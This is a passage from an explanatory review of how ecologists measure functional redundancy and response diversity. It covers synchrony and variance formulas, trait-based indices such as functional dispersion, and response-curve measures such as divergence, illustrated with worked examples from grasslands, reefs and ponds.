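Spare capacity depends on the number of animals as well as the number of species. *Predicting the consequences of disperser extinction* (Rumeu, 2017) argues that forecasts of how losing animal partners will affect plants must consider both. Ten species of seed disperser may spread too few seeds if each is scarce. One abundant species may spread plenty, but the plants lose that supply if that species declines.

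Surviving species can sometimes add capacity by multiplying. Ives and Carpenter (2007), in *Stability and Diversity of Ecosystems*, used a computer model to build thousands of random communities of competing species and then removed the most common species from each. Communities with more species then lost more additional species, but their survivors also compensated more strongly. In communities of 12 species, combined abundance rose on average. The result is encouraging for the loss of a single dominant species, but, like the removal experiments in grasslands, it does not test a drought that hits all the competitors at once.

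Extra species can also increase the stress on a community. Griffin and colleagues suggest that a more diverse grassland may need more water if it grows more plant matter, so an equally severe drought would leave each plant with a larger shortfall. That could outweigh the benefit of a wider range of drought tolerances.

### When the most important species are the most sensitive

In the calculations so far, every species contributes equally. On a reef where one species removes 60 kilograms of algae a week and four others remove 10 each, a heatwave that kills one species at random reduces weekly removal by 20 kilograms on average, and by only 10 in four cases out of five. If the main grazer is the species least able to tolerate heat, the loss is always 60. The species differ in their responses in either case, so response diversity alone does not guarantee that the function continues.

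Díaz and colleagues developed a method for assessing this risk. They compare each species' effect on a function, per individual or per gram, with its ability to maintain its numbers under a particular pressure. The risk is greatest when the species with the largest effects are the least tolerant and related species share both characteristics, because losing one group of relatives can then remove all the species important to the function at once.

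In a study of 33 Mediterranean bird species that spread the seeds of woody plants, large birds such as crows and thrushes provided much of the long-distance dispersal. They are also likely to suffer most from hunting, because larger birds typically reproduce more slowly. Losing the more vulnerable half of the species would remove all the most important long-distance dispersers. Hunting posed a much lower risk to overall seed dispersal, because the birds that contribute most to it vary more in size. A forest could therefore keep most of its seed dispersal but lose the ability to colonise distant patches of land.

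The estimate is indirect, because Díaz and colleagues inferred each bird's tolerance of hunting from its body size instead of measuring how its numbers changed. Long-distance dispersal was also the only one of their five case studies with a high risk. Among 45 plant species from around Sheffield in England, only 16 could tolerate severe soil disturbance, but these included plants with fast, moderate and slow litter decomposition, in much the same proportions as the original 45. Tolerance of disturbance had almost no correlation with decomposition rate, so losing nearly two-thirds of the species would change decomposition little.

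Larsen, Williams and Kremen (2005), in *Extinction order and altered community structure rapidly disrupt ecosystem functioning*, studied two groups of animals in damaged habitats, bees that pollinate crops in California and dung beetles on newly formed islands in Venezuela. In both groups, large species tended to perform their function most efficiently and to be the most prone to local extinction. Simulated communities lost more of that function when species disappeared in a realistic order than when they disappeared at random. Experiments that assemble communities at random may therefore underestimate how much function real disturbances remove.

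### Two models from 1999

Two groups of theorists showed in 1999 how differing responses can protect a function. Yachi and Loreau modelled an ecosystem whose species vary in productivity as the environment fluctuates. They considered one case in which all species contribute equally, so the ecosystem's productivity is the average of theirs, and another in which whichever species is most productive at the time dominates and determines the ecosystem's productivity.

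When a community's productivity is the average of its species' productivities, extra species make it steadier without changing its long-run mean. When the most productive species determines the community's productivity, extra species can also raise the mean. For example, if each species' productivity is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, independently of the others, one species averages 0.5, the best of two averages 0.67, and the best of five averages 0.83. If all five respond identically, they are always equally productive, and the mean stays at 0.5.

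Yachi and Loreau also found that mean productivity levels off with fewer species when each species' responses vary more. For example, if each species is equally likely to have a productivity of 0 or 1, the best of three averages 0.88. Further species add little to the mean and are redundant in that sense. This result assumes that a species well suited to the conditions can take over quickly, but a slow-growing coral or tree may not do so before conditions change again.

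In *Stability and variability in competitive communities*, Ives, Gross and Klug (1999) concluded that the number of competing species and the strength of their competition have little effect in themselves on the variability of the whole community. Diversity can stabilise the community by adding species that respond differently to the environment. "It's not the number of species per se," Anthony Ives said in a university news article, *Biodiversity as insurance in the face of change* (Devitt 1999), adding that a larger number makes it more likely that some species will tolerate a given change. This agrees with the variance formula, in which extra species reduce variability if r is less than 1 and have no effect if r equals 1.

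The finding about competition is surprising, because one might expect competitors to stabilise the total by expanding whenever a rival declines. Loreau and de Mazancourt (2013), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability*, explain why this usually fails. For a community of species that are identical except in their responses to the environment, they derived a formula for the variance of total biomass relative to the square of its mean. With simplified symbols, it is

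relative variance = (φE + D/N)/[g(2 − g)]

Here φ is the synchrony of the species' responses, E is the variance in growth that the environment causes, D is the variance from chance births and deaths, N is the mean total biomass and g is the species' maximum growth rate. Competition enters only through N. Stronger competition reduces total biomass, which increases the effect of chance births and deaths and makes the total less stable. Lower synchrony directly reduces the part of the variance that the environment causes.

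In a simulation of two species that responded independently to the environment, their biomasses had a correlation of 0.02 without competition, and the standard deviation of the total was 2.8% of its mean. With strong competition, the correlation fell to −0.74, but the standard deviation rose to 4.3% of the mean because the larger fluctuations in each population outweighed the cancelling between them. The variance formula shows why: a lower r brings no benefit if s² rises enough to offset it. When one grazer increases as another declines, ecologists therefore cannot assume that the two are making total grazing steadier.

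### Unequal species, lasting change and newcomers

Both the simple variance formula and many of the models treat species as more alike than they are. When variances are unequal, an average correlation can be misleading. If two of three species fluctuate in step and the third does the exact opposite, the average correlation is −1/3, whatever the size of the fluctuations. If all three fluctuate equally, synchrony is 0.11. If the third fluctuates twice as much as each of the others, it cancels them out and synchrony is zero. If it fluctuates only a tenth as much, as a rare species might, it offsets little of their fluctuation and synchrony is 0.82.

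Thibaut and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring synchrony as the variance of the total divided by the square of the sum of the species' standard deviations. The variability of the whole community, relative to its mean, then equals the average variability of its species, weighted by abundance, multiplied by the square root of synchrony. This relationship holds for any mixture of abundances and correlations, and implies that an uneven community can be steadier than an even one if its dominant species is very stable.

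Differences in growth rate complicate the result about competition. Loreau and de Mazancourt found that mixing fast-growing and slow-growing species can sometimes stabilise the total, and that strong competition can help there. This works under narrower conditions than differing responses to the environment do, and the benefit is usually smaller. In their simulations of communities whose species differed in every respect, competition was often stabilising when it was weak and there were few species, but became destabilising as either the strength of competition or the number of species increased.

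Most of this theory also assumes that abundances fluctuate around a fixed mean with a fixed variance. This assumption suits temporary fluctuations better than lasting trends, which can also distort the correlations. If all the species in a new experimental plot start out scarce, they increase together and look more synchronous than they will be later. If some start out too abundant and others too scarce, they move in opposite directions for a while, and the community looks better insured than it is.

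Finally, the basic models describe closed communities, in which no new species arrive. Real ecosystems also gain species, and a newcomer can sometimes restore a lost function. Díaz and colleagues cite the ship rat in New Zealand, an invasive species that appears to have partly replaced nearly extinct native birds as a pollinator of certain plants. The rat tolerates the changes that followed European colonisation far better than the birds do. Other newcomers create hazards that a count of lost species would miss. Tussock grasses, for example, have made parts of Mediterranean Spain more flammable.

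## Measuring redundancy and response diversity from traits

To use the variance formula, an ecologist has to know how species fluctuate together, which usually takes years of records. The ecologist can instead measure traits such as a plant's height or bark thickness in minutes, or look them up in a database, and use them to infer what the species does in its ecosystem and how it is likely to react to change.

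### Effect traits and response traits

Effect traits determine what a species does, and response traits determine how it reacts to change. Díaz and colleagues list effect traits such as leaf nitrogen, which speeds up nutrient cycling, and burrowing, which alters the soil. Their response traits include thick bark, which helps a tree survive fire, and soil animals' ability to withstand drying out.

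*Predicting changes in community composition and ecosystem functioning from plant traits* (Lavorel and Garnier, 2002) tested whether plants that respond alike to the environment also affect the ecosystem alike, as earlier vegetation models had assumed. It compared the traits behind plants' responses to nutrients and fire with the traits behind two effects, productivity and flammability. The traits behind the response to nutrients overlapped strongly with those behind productivity, because both depend on whether a plant acquires resources quickly or conserves them. The traits behind the response to fire had little direct overlap with those behind flammability. Lavorel and Garnier expected little direct overlap for disturbances in general, since recovery depends largely on seeds and regrowth, which have little to do with how an adult plant uses carbon and nutrients.

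Ecological insurance depends on how much the traits that determine a plant's function overlap with those that determine its response to environmental change. If the same traits determine both, a change that removes the sensitive plants also removes the function they perform. If different traits are involved, plants that perform the same function can differ in whether they survive.

Shahid Naeem and Justin Wright also distinguished the two kinds of trait in 2003, and Suding, Lavorel and colleagues (2008), in *Scaling environmental change through the community-level*, built the distinction into an equation. A species contributes its abundance, n, multiplied by its effect per individual or per gram, E. An environmental change multiplies its abundance by R. If the contributions simply add up, then

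function after the change = n₁R₁E₁ + n₂R₂E₂ + …

Effect traits help to predict E, and response traits help to predict R. Suppose a pasture has 100 plants of each of two grasses, and every plant produces 2 grams of forage. If a drought leaves 50 plants of the first grass and 150 of the second, the total stays at 400 grams. If instead each plant of the first grass produces 3 grams and each plant of the second produces 1, the pasture still starts with 400 grams, but the same drought reduces the total to 300.

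A species' R includes the direct effect of the drought and whatever the species gains when its competitors decline, so the same grass may have a different R in a different pasture.

### Sorting species into groups

Laliberté, Wells and colleagues (2010), in *Land-use intensification reduces functional redundancy and response diversity in plant communities*, used the two kinds of trait to measure redundancy and response diversity separately. Their procedure has four steps:

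1. Choose traits that influence ecosystem processes, and compare every pair of species on them.
2. Cluster the species into functional groups whose members have similar effect traits.
3. Count the species from each group at each site. This is the group's functional redundancy.
4. Measure how widely the response traits of those species are spread, giving more weight to the abundant ones. This is the group's response diversity.

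Thornhill, Biggs and colleagues later applied the procedure to insects, snails and other pond invertebrates in *The functional response and resilience in small waterbodies along land-use and environmental gradients*, which describes the clustering in detail. They compared species with Gower dissimilarity, which can combine measured and categorical traits. For a measured trait, it divides the difference between two species by the range across all species. For a categorical trait, the difference is 0 if the two species match and 1 if they do not. The dissimilarity is the average of these values over all the traits.

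For example, if two plants are 20 and 50 centimetres tall, and heights in the whole set range from 10 to 110 centimetres, they differ in height by 0.3. If only one of them fixes nitrogen, they differ by 1 on that trait, and their overall dissimilarity is 0.65.

A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merges the most similar species or groups, which produces a tree diagram. Thornhill and colleagues used Ward's method, in which each merger adds as little as possible to the variation within groups. They chose where to cut the tree by eye, aiming for groups of fairly consistent size, and then tested whether the groups were distinct.

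Measured redundancy depends on where the researcher cuts the tree. Twelve grass species have an average redundancy of six species per group if the researcher cuts the tree into two groups, and three if into four. Comparisons between sites are more reliable than the counts themselves, provided that the researcher uses the same groups at every site.

### How functional dispersion works

The measure of spread in the last step is functional dispersion, an index from Laliberté and Legendre (2010), in *A distance-based framework for measuring functional diversity from multiple traits*. It is the weighted mean distance of the species from their weighted centroid, which is their average position when abundant species count for more. If a₁ is the abundance of the first species and x₁ its trait value, the centroid is

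c = (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …)/(a₁ + a₂ + …)

If z₁ is the distance from the first species to the centroid, functional dispersion is

FDis = (a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …)/(a₁ + a₂ + …)

With several traits, the centroid is a point in a space with one dimension per trait, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

Suppose a functional group consists of equally common grass species, each with a score for drought tolerance. The following three groups all have a centroid of 5.

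| Drought scores | Redundancy | Distances from the centroid | Functional dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | 3 | 4, 0, 4 | 2.67 |
| 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 6 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| 1, 9 | 2 | 4, 4 | 4 |

The six grasses have twice the redundancy of the three but only an eighth of their dispersion. If the group of three loses its middle grass, its redundancy falls but its response diversity rises (last row). By this measure, losing a species can therefore increase a group's response diversity, even though the remaining species differ from each other no more than before.

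*Measuring Functional Diversity from Multiple Traits, and Other Tools for Functional Ecology* (Laliberté, Legendre and Shipley 2026), the manual for software that calculates the index, describes it as unaffected by the number of species. This is true of the formula, but a single species has no spread, and the 2010 procedure gives a response diversity of zero to any group with one species or none. Redundancy and response diversity must therefore fall together when a group shrinks from two species to one.

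The pond data suggest that this link can be strong. Thornhill and colleagues found a positive association between redundancy and dispersion of 0.38 for whole communities and 0.78 within functional groups on a transformed scale, equivalent to correlations of about 0.36 and 0.65. They attribute the higher figure to the large number of tied ranks, and groups with one species or none would produce many such ties. Groups that small are of little use for testing whether response diversity adds information beyond the number of species.

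Thornhill and colleagues weighted by abundance because the dominant species often contribute most to ecosystem functioning. But if the middle grass in the group of three makes up 98% of the plants and the others 1% each, dispersion falls from 2.67 to 0.08, below that of the six similar grasses. The scarce grasses could still be the ones that spread in a drought or a very wet year, as Walker, Kinzig and Langridge proposed for the minor species in their Australian rangeland. The weighted index describes the response diversity of the plants that contribute most today, and may undervalue the scarce ones that could replace them.

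The index also does not show where on the scale the species lie. Three grasses that all score 9 have a dispersion of zero, and so do three that all score 1, although a drought would threaten only the second group. An ecologist who knows that drought is coming should look at the average tolerance as well as the spread.

### Redundancy without groups

Francesco de Bello and Carlo Ricotta helped to develop a measure of redundancy that does not require anyone to cut species into groups. It subtracts the trait-based diversity of a community from its species diversity:

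redundancy = D − Q

Species diversity, D, is the probability that two individuals picked at random belong to different species. It equals 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …), where p₁ is the first species' share of total abundance. Q is the average trait dissimilarity between two individuals picked at random, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every species has identical effect traits, Q is zero and redundancy equals D. If every species is as different from the others as possible, Q equals D and redundancy is zero.

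Suppose each pair of the three grasses in the earlier example differs by 0.1 in effect traits. D is 0.67 and Q is 0.07, so redundancy is 0.6. With six grasses that differ by the same amount, D is 0.83, Q is 0.08 and redundancy is 0.75. The measure correctly gives the six grasses more redundancy, but it does not use drought scores, so it cannot show that the three are better insured against drought.

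Adding the drought scores to the other traits would make the problem worse. If they raised the average dissimilarity among the three varied grasses to 0.5, redundancy would fall to 0.33, and the variety that protects the pasture would look like a shortage of substitutes. Effect and response traits therefore need separate calculations. Q, or Rao's quadratic entropy, could replace functional dispersion as the measure of how widely response traits vary within a group. The software manual reports that the two indices were highly correlated in simulations.

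*Land-use change undermines the stability of avian functional diversity* uses another continuous measure. It treats the traits of a bird community as a cloud with many dimensions, divides the cloud into cells and calculates how many species the community could lose from each cell, on average, without the cloud shrinking. This measure allows for variation within species, since each species occupies a region of the cloud instead of a single point. It measures only redundancy, not response diversity.

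### Land use on 18 gradients

Laliberté, Wells and colleagues applied their procedure to more than 2,800 plant species on 18 gradients of land-use intensity in five biomes (major types of environment, such as forest and grassland). Intensification included fertilising land and removing more plant matter from it. The data came from nine countries, and the team used 12 effect traits and 12 response traits, according to a conference abstract by members of the same team (DeClerck, Flynn and colleagues, 2009).

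A meta-analysis of separate datasets by Laliberté, Wells and colleagues found that intensification significantly reduced both redundancy and response diversity, though the relationships varied considerably from one gradient to another. They concluded that more intensive management can make ecosystems more vulnerable to future disturbances. They inferred this from traits and did not follow the plant communities through a later drought or fire to see which ones kept functioning.

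Mori and colleagues write that response diversity and redundancy both fell significantly "for all 18 existing datasets", but also that response diversity can increase with intensification, sometimes dramatically. The second statement concerns individual functional groups, so the two are consistent if the first refers to the pooled result. DeClerck and colleagues confirm this reading, reporting that both measures fell overall but rose in some functional groups and followed different patterns in others. The study therefore supports a claim about the average effect of intensification on plants, but not a prediction that every group on a newly fertilised meadow will lose response diversity.

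Newcomers can also produce an increase. Mori and colleagues describe a dominant species that disappears because it cannot tolerate the new land use. Several species from outside then share the resources it used, so the functional group ends up with more species and probably more varied responses.

Other studies also found mixed effects. In *What does species richness tell us about functional trait diversity?*, Mayfield, Bonser and colleagues (2010) dispute the assumption that more intensive land use always reduces the number of species and, in turn, trait diversity. In the bird study, redundancy was higher in disturbed than in pristine natural vegetation, but much lower in cropland and heavily built-up areas. A gradient limited to light disturbance could therefore show the opposite trend in redundancy from one that includes cropland.

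In the ponds, agriculture had a slight positive association with both redundancy (mean effect 0.09) and response diversity (0.07), where 0 means no relationship. The seven studies covered 387 sites in England and Wales. Built-up land within 500 metres had a similarly small positive association with response diversity and no clear association with redundancy. Shade reduced both measures, and larger ponds and those with more emergent plants, such as reeds, scored higher on both.

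Thornhill and colleagues treated each functional group in each pond as a separate observation. Groups in the same pond share its conditions, so the analysis may overstate the certainty of such small effects. Even so, the pond data show no sign of the decline seen in the pooled plant data.

### Plant height and other difficult traits

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a trait is an effect trait or a response trait. Mori and colleagues note that Laliberté, Wells and colleagues classified plant height as an effect trait, while Duffy and colleagues treated it as a response trait in 2009. Both choices are defensible. Lavorel and Garnier list height among the traits that determine how much carbon a plant stores and how much light it captures, and among those that help it survive fire, by keeping its buds above the flames. Laliberté, Shipley and colleagues (2012), in *Which plant traits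 determine abundance under long-term shifts in soil resource availability*, found that lighter grazing favoured taller plants in a 27-year grassland experiment, so height also influences how plants respond to grazing.

Measured response diversity can depend on whether researchers use a trait to form functional groups or only as a response trait. For example, if height determines how plants react to grazing, grouping plants by height will put those that tend to react alike in the same group, and part of the low response diversity will come from the grouping. If researchers use height only as a response trait, short and tall plants can share a group, and its response diversity to grazing will look greater.

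Sometimes the overlap between effect and response traits is real and important, as when tall plants capture most of the light and also suffer most from grazing. Suding and colleagues point out that a complete match between effect and response groups reinforces the impact of environmental change, whereas a function may be resilient if each effect group contains the full range of responses. Reclassifying height from an effect trait to a response trait, or the reverse, does not show which case applies to a pasture. Researchers can run the analysis with each classification and check whether their conclusion changes.

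Grouping species also turns gradual differences into sharp ones. Nearly identical plants can fall into different groups, and plants in the same group can still use resources in subtly different ways. Mori and colleagues object that the 2010 analysis assumes species with similar effect traits are always redundant. A plant that is dormant in most years would count as a full member of its group, however little it contributed.

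### Variation within species and false variety

Most of these studies give each species a single average value for each trait, but individuals differ. A tree can adjust the size, lifespan, nitrogen content and dry matter content of each leaf to the light that leaf receives. The average does not capture this flexibility, which may help the species cope with change. Reinelt (2021), in *Intraspecific plant trait variation and grassland ecosystem function*, notes that many trait-based studies leave out variation within species.

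Averages can still be accurate enough for some purposes. Botany One's *Methods for analysing the response of vegetation to land use* describes a comparison of 69 grassland communities in which trait database estimates of leaf dry matter content correlated well with measurements, once the researchers allowed for temperature. This is reassuring for one leaf trait, but it does not show that database values work equally well for root depth or seed survival.

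A more basic problem is that a trait is only a proxy for a response. Díaz and colleagues explain that different combinations of traits can produce the same tolerance. One plant may survive drought and fire because its leaves resist drying, another because it resprouts from buds underground, and a third because it regrows from seed. These plants would be far apart in trait space and give high functional dispersion, yet all three populations might persist equally well. The opposite error is also possible, since an unmeasured trait may make plants with the same scores respond differently.

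Using more traits does not necessarily give a better measure of response diversity. A group of grasses may vary widely in seed size and flowering time but hardly at all in drought tolerance. The group would score as diverse on an index that combines these traits, but a drought could still harm every grass. *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities* instead calculates functional dispersion from a matrix of how dissimilar the species' responses are. Other methods start from observed growth or abundance.

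The case for traits is mainly practical. Few research teams could measure how 2,800 plant species respond to grazing, fertiliser, drought and fire, but trait data already exist for many species whose responses nobody has measured. Traits also let ecologists predict responses before a disturbance, when managers can still act.

Díaz and colleagues regard observed responses as perhaps the most direct evidence of tolerance, but warn against comparing them at face value unless all the species experienced the same intensity of change. For example, a bird species that has barely declined may tolerate hunting well, or may live where nobody hunts.

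Researchers can reduce the risk of misleading trait scores by choosing traits for a particular function and threat. Mori and colleagues recommend first identifying the most important functions, then the effect traits that drive them, then the main disturbances and the response traits relevant to them. For example, to assess how well a pasture's forage is insured against drought, an ecologist could group the plants by traits that govern forage production and then compare their root depth, water storage and ability to resprout. The ecologist would include seed size only if regrowth from seed helps these plants recover.

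## Measuring response diversity from species' response curves

A trait such as root depth only suggests how a plant will react to drought. A more direct approach is to record how well each species does under a range of conditions. Ross, Petchey and colleagues (2023) turned this approach into a general method in *How to measure response diversity*. They reported that few field or laboratory studies had explicitly measured response diversity at the time.

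### From curves to slopes

The method starts with a performance-environment curve for each species, which shows how its growth or abundance changes along an environmental gradient such as temperature. A researcher might grow the species at five temperatures, measure its population growth rate at each, and fit a smooth curve to the results. Fitting a curve rather than a straight line matters because many species do best at an intermediate temperature.

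The researcher then calculates the slope of each species' curve at each point on the gradient. A slope of +2 at 25 °C means that a little warming raises growth at a rate of 2 units per degree, and a slope of −2 means that it lowers growth at the same rate. The researcher then compares the slopes of all the species at the same temperature. Slopes are more useful here than the heights of the curves because a fast-growing and a slow-growing species can react to warming in the same way.

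*Exploring the biotic drivers of ecological stability through a global collaborative network*, a set of slides on the method by Ross and Petchey, contrasts it with the trait-based approach and with a statistical test of whether species respond differently to the environment. The test gives only a yes or no answer, so two species that both decline in warm water, one faster than the other, could pass it as easily as two species that respond in opposite directions.

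### Dissimilarity and divergence

Ross and colleagues use two measures to distinguish those cases. Response dissimilarity, calculated from the distance between every pair of slopes, measures how much species' responses differ, whatever their direction. According to Kunze, Petchey and colleagues (2025), in *Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community Stability*, it ranges from 1, when all the species respond identically, to 2, when their responses are as dissimilar as possible.

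Response divergence is a measure of how far species respond in opposite directions, so that gains can offset losses. It depends only on the highest slope, max, and the lowest, min:

divergence = [(max − min) − ||max| − |min||]/(max − min)

The vertical bars denote absolute value. The formula takes the range of the slopes, subtracts the amount by which the two extremes differ in absolute value, and divides the result by the range. Divergence is 1 when the steepest gain and the steepest loss are equally steep, and 0 when all the slopes have the same sign. If all the slopes are equal, the range is zero and the formula is undefined, so divergence counts as 0.

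Suppose three grazing species respond to warming with slopes of +2, +0.5 and −1. The range is 3 and the absolute values of the extremes differ by 1, so divergence is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. If two species instead have slopes of −1 and −3, the range is 2 and the absolute values also differ by 2, so divergence is 0. One species declines three times as steeply as the other, but because both decline, neither offsets the other's losses.

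Dissimilarity alone does not show whether species respond in the same direction or in opposite directions. Slopes of −3 and −1 differ by 2, as do slopes of −1 and +1, so both pairs have the same dissimilarity. Divergence is 0 for the first pair, whose slopes are both negative, and 1 for the second, whose slopes have opposite signs.

Divergence ignores every species between the extremes. If one species gains 2 units per degree and nine species each lose 2, divergence is 1, even though the ten together lose 16 units per degree. The formula also gives a rare species as much weight as a dominant one. A high value means that some offsetting is possible, but not necessarily enough to maintain the function.

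### The same species at different temperatures

Both measures can change along the gradient. Suppose that three grazers grow best at 24, 26 and 28 °C, and that the growth of each population, in percent per year, is

growth = 20 − (temperature − optimum)²/2

The slope of each curve is then simply the optimum minus the temperature.

| Temperature | Slopes of the three species | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
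| 23 °C | +1, +3, +5 | 0 |
| 25 °C | −1, +1, +3 | 0.5 |
| 26 °C | −2, 0, +2 | 1 |
| 27 °C | −3, −1, +1 | 0.5 |
| 29 °C | −5, −3, −1 | 0 |

The slopes differ by the same amounts in every row, so dissimilarity stays constant. Divergence rises from 0 to 1 and then falls, because all three species gain from warming in cool water and all three lose in warm water. One species' gain can offset another's loss only at intermediate temperatures.

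A researcher can summarize divergence in a single number by taking its median along the gradient, but the median depends on where the gradient starts and stops. For these species, the median divergence at whole degrees is 0.5 from 25 to 27 °C but 0 from 23 to 29 °C.

A slope also describes only a small change, so divergence calculated from slopes can overstate the insurance against a large one. At 26 °C the three species have a divergence of 1. If a heatwave warms the water from 26 to 29 °C, their growth changes by −10.5, −4.5 and +1.5 percentage points, and the divergence of those changes is only 0.25. If the water reaches 31 °C, growth falls in all three species and divergence is 0. Kunze and colleagues, who studied pulse disturbances, avoided this error by using the difference between disturbed and undisturbed conditions instead of the slope.

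The result also depends on how performance is measured. Ross and Petchey apply the method to four species of protist (single-celled organisms) at temperatures from 18 to 26 °C. Median dissimilarity was 1.18 for population growth rate and 1.07 for carrying capacity, the largest population the conditions could support. These medians are not strictly comparable because the slopes are in different units, but the direction of the slopes is easier to interpret. Growth rate rose with temperature in some cases and fell in others, while the slopes for carrying capacity were mostly negative. The four species therefore had less scope to offset one another's losses in carrying capacity than in growth rate.

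### Several changes at once

Several environmental variables can change at once, as when a warming estuary also becomes saltier or a fertilised meadow also dries out. Polazzo, Limberger and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Response Diversity of Ecological Communities Experiencing Multifarious Environmental Change*, point out that existing measures of response diversity covered only one variable, and they extend the method to several.

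With two environmental variables, a species' response curve becomes a surface whose height is the species' growth. The slope of this surface depends on the direction in which the environment changes, just as the steepness of a hill depends on which way a person walks across it. Polazzo and colleagues therefore take the slope of each species' surface in the direction of the environmental change.

Suppose that two species of snail graze algae in an estuary, and that the effects of temperature and salinity on their growth add up. Each degree of warming raises snail A's growth by 2 units and snail B's by 3. Each unit of added salinity lowers A's growth by 3 units and B's by 2.

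| Change in the estuary | Snail A | Snail B | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One degree warmer | +2 | +3 | 0 |
| One unit saltier | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Warmer and saltier | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Warmer and less salty | +5 | +5 | 0 |

Studying temperature and salinity separately would suggest that neither snail species, A or B, can compensate for the other's losses. But when both variables rise together, B's gain exactly offsets A's loss. Real response surfaces can be more complicated, since warming might do more harm in salty water than in fresh water.

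If ecologists know how conditions will change, they can calculate response diversity for those changes. If they do not, Polazzo and colleagues suggest estimating response capacity, a community's ability to respond to any possible set of future changes. A crude measure for the snails is the share of all possible directions of change in which one gains and the other loses. That share is only about an eighth, so the snails are poorly insured against an unknown future, although they are perfectly matched for one possible future. This estimate is based on treating a degree of warming and a unit of salinity as steps of equal size, and a different assumption would change it.

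Polazzo and colleagues identify three influences on response diversity when several variables fluctuate: how much species differ in their responses to each variable, how strongly each variable affects them, and the average conditions over time. If salinity hardly affects growth, for example, differences in how species respond to it add little to response diversity.

### Balance between gains and losses

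The measure in *The imbalance of nature* (Polazzo, Hämmig and colleagues, 2025) reflects how responses are distributed across the whole community. Kunze and colleagues explain balance as symmetry around zero, where some species' gains cancel others' losses. The measure therefore handles the case of one winner and nine losers, whose divergence was the maximum of 1 but whose mean response of −1.6 is far from balanced.

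Kunze and colleagues note that balance also arises when no species responds to the change at all, so a community can be balanced without response diversity. Ten grazer species unaffected by heat, for example, would be perfectly balanced. Their grazing would be safe from a heatwave because none of them responds to heat. The insurance that Elmqvist and colleagues described in 2003 comes instead from differences in how species respond.

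In *RDN @ BES2025*, a summary of a conference session, Petchey and Polazzo (2025) describe the finding about imbalance as showing that communities are most stable when species' fundamental responses are more similar. That wording could mislead, because species that all decline steeply also have similar responses, but those responses are badly unbalanced.

The newest variant, from Polazzo, Hämmig and colleagues (2026) in *Community Performance Curves predict ecosystem stability despite interactions*, combines the species' curves into one community curve and measures how much it varies relative to its mean, without using slopes. For the three grazers with optima of 24, 26 and 28 °C, the sum of the growth rates is 56 at 26 °C, 54.5 at 25 or 27 °C, and 42.5 at 23 or 29 °C. The combined curve is nearly flat near 26 °C and falls on both sides, so the community should be steady while the water stays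 near that temperature.

Combining whole response curves keeps information that a list of optimum temperatures would lose, such as the breadth of each curve and how much the curves overlap. A refined version of the measure gives more weight to the conditions that occur most often. Two reefs with the same fishes could then have different response diversity values because one has a more variable climate.

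### Species alone and species among competitors

All these calculations need data on species' responses, which are of two main kinds. A fundamental response is how a species responds in isolation, measured for example by its growth rate in a flask with no other species. A realised response is how it responds in its community, where competitors and other neighbours also affect it.

A species' fundamental and realised responses to a disturbance can have opposite signs. Kunze and colleagues give the example of a species that suffers slightly from a disturbance but becomes more abundant because its competitors suffer much more. Its fundamental response is negative and its realised response is positive.

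Fundamental responses separate a species' own sensitivity from the effects of its neighbours. Researchers can measure them before a disturbance happens and use them for any combination of the same species. But they have to isolate and grow every species, which is practical for protists but hardly for forest trees or parrotfish. The results may also apply poorly where species interact strongly.

Realised responses are closer than fundamental responses to what happens in nature, and researchers can obtain them from field surveys or from experiments on whole communities. Kunze and colleagues assembled 134 such experiments from 44 publications. None included the single-species data needed for fundamental responses, so they could use only realised responses. The drawback of realised responses is that they are specific to the community in which they were measured.

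For these experiments, Kunze and colleagues compared each species' biomass or abundance in disturbed and undisturbed communities at each sampling date:

response = (disturbed − undisturbed)/(disturbed + undisturbed)

The response was then summed over the course of the experiment. On any one date, the response lies between −1 and 1, which makes species of very different abundance comparable but can hide how much the community has lost. Suppose a disturbance reduces one grazer species' biomass from 30 kilograms to 10 and increases another's from 3 kilograms to 9. The responses are −0.5 and +0.5, so divergence is 1 and the mean response is zero, but total biomass has fallen from 33 kilograms to 19.

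Realised responses also make it harder to separate cause from effect. If one grazer multiplies because another has died, its increase is functional compensation, which is the outcome response diversity is supposed to predict. Total biomass is also the sum of the species' biomasses, so some association between the species' realised responses and the stability of the total follows from arithmetic.

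Estimating response curves from field surveys requires further compromises. *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities* derived abundance curves from 150 plots, ordered from the least to the most intensively used. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged each species' abundance over ten neighbouring plots in that order and included only species that grew in at least 25 plots. This left 96 of 149 species and excluded the scarcer ones, which might matter most after a change. The curves also compare different places, so they may not show exactly how a single meadow would change as farmers intensify its use.

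Long records make it possible to follow response diversity in one place over time. National Taiwan University describes a method, published in 2026, that estimates response diversity from time series alone. Chih-hao Hsieh and colleagues applied it to 40 years of monthly plankton data from Lake Geneva, a kind of record that few ecosystems have. They allowed each species' responses to the environment and to other organisms to change over time, so the lake's response diversity also varies with the circumstances.

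### Choices that ecologists have not settled

Researchers disagree on how to summarise a set of responses. *Large-scale environmental DNA survey reveals niche axes*, a study of coastal fish, used the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the species. Badly estimated outliers strongly affect divergence but have less influence on the interquartile range. However, the interquartile range also gives less weight to the most unusual species, which might be the only ones that gain on a warming coast.

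Ross, Barros and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 researchers in the field for *Expert-led priorities for a response diversity research agenda in ecology*. Of these, 41% considered the concept of response diversity clear and 45% did not. Ten thought it had a widely accepted definition, but they disagreed about what it was. The survey took place in August and September 2023, a few months after the slope method appeared and before the work on several stressors and imbalance, so it does not show what researchers think of the newer measures. Petchey and Polazzo still noted a wide range of views among participants at a meeting in December 2025.

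Definitions of response diversity differ on whether the species must perform the same function. The 2003 definition requires this, but several later ones do not. In a survey that let respondents choose any number of definitions, about 38% of the choices were definitions that mentioned a shared function, and 33% were for variation in how species respond to environmental change, without that requirement. The choice of definition affects the measured response diversity. If heat reduces a reef's grazers and benefits its plankton-eaters, divergence across all the fishes is high, but divergence among the grazers may be zero, and the algae will spread.

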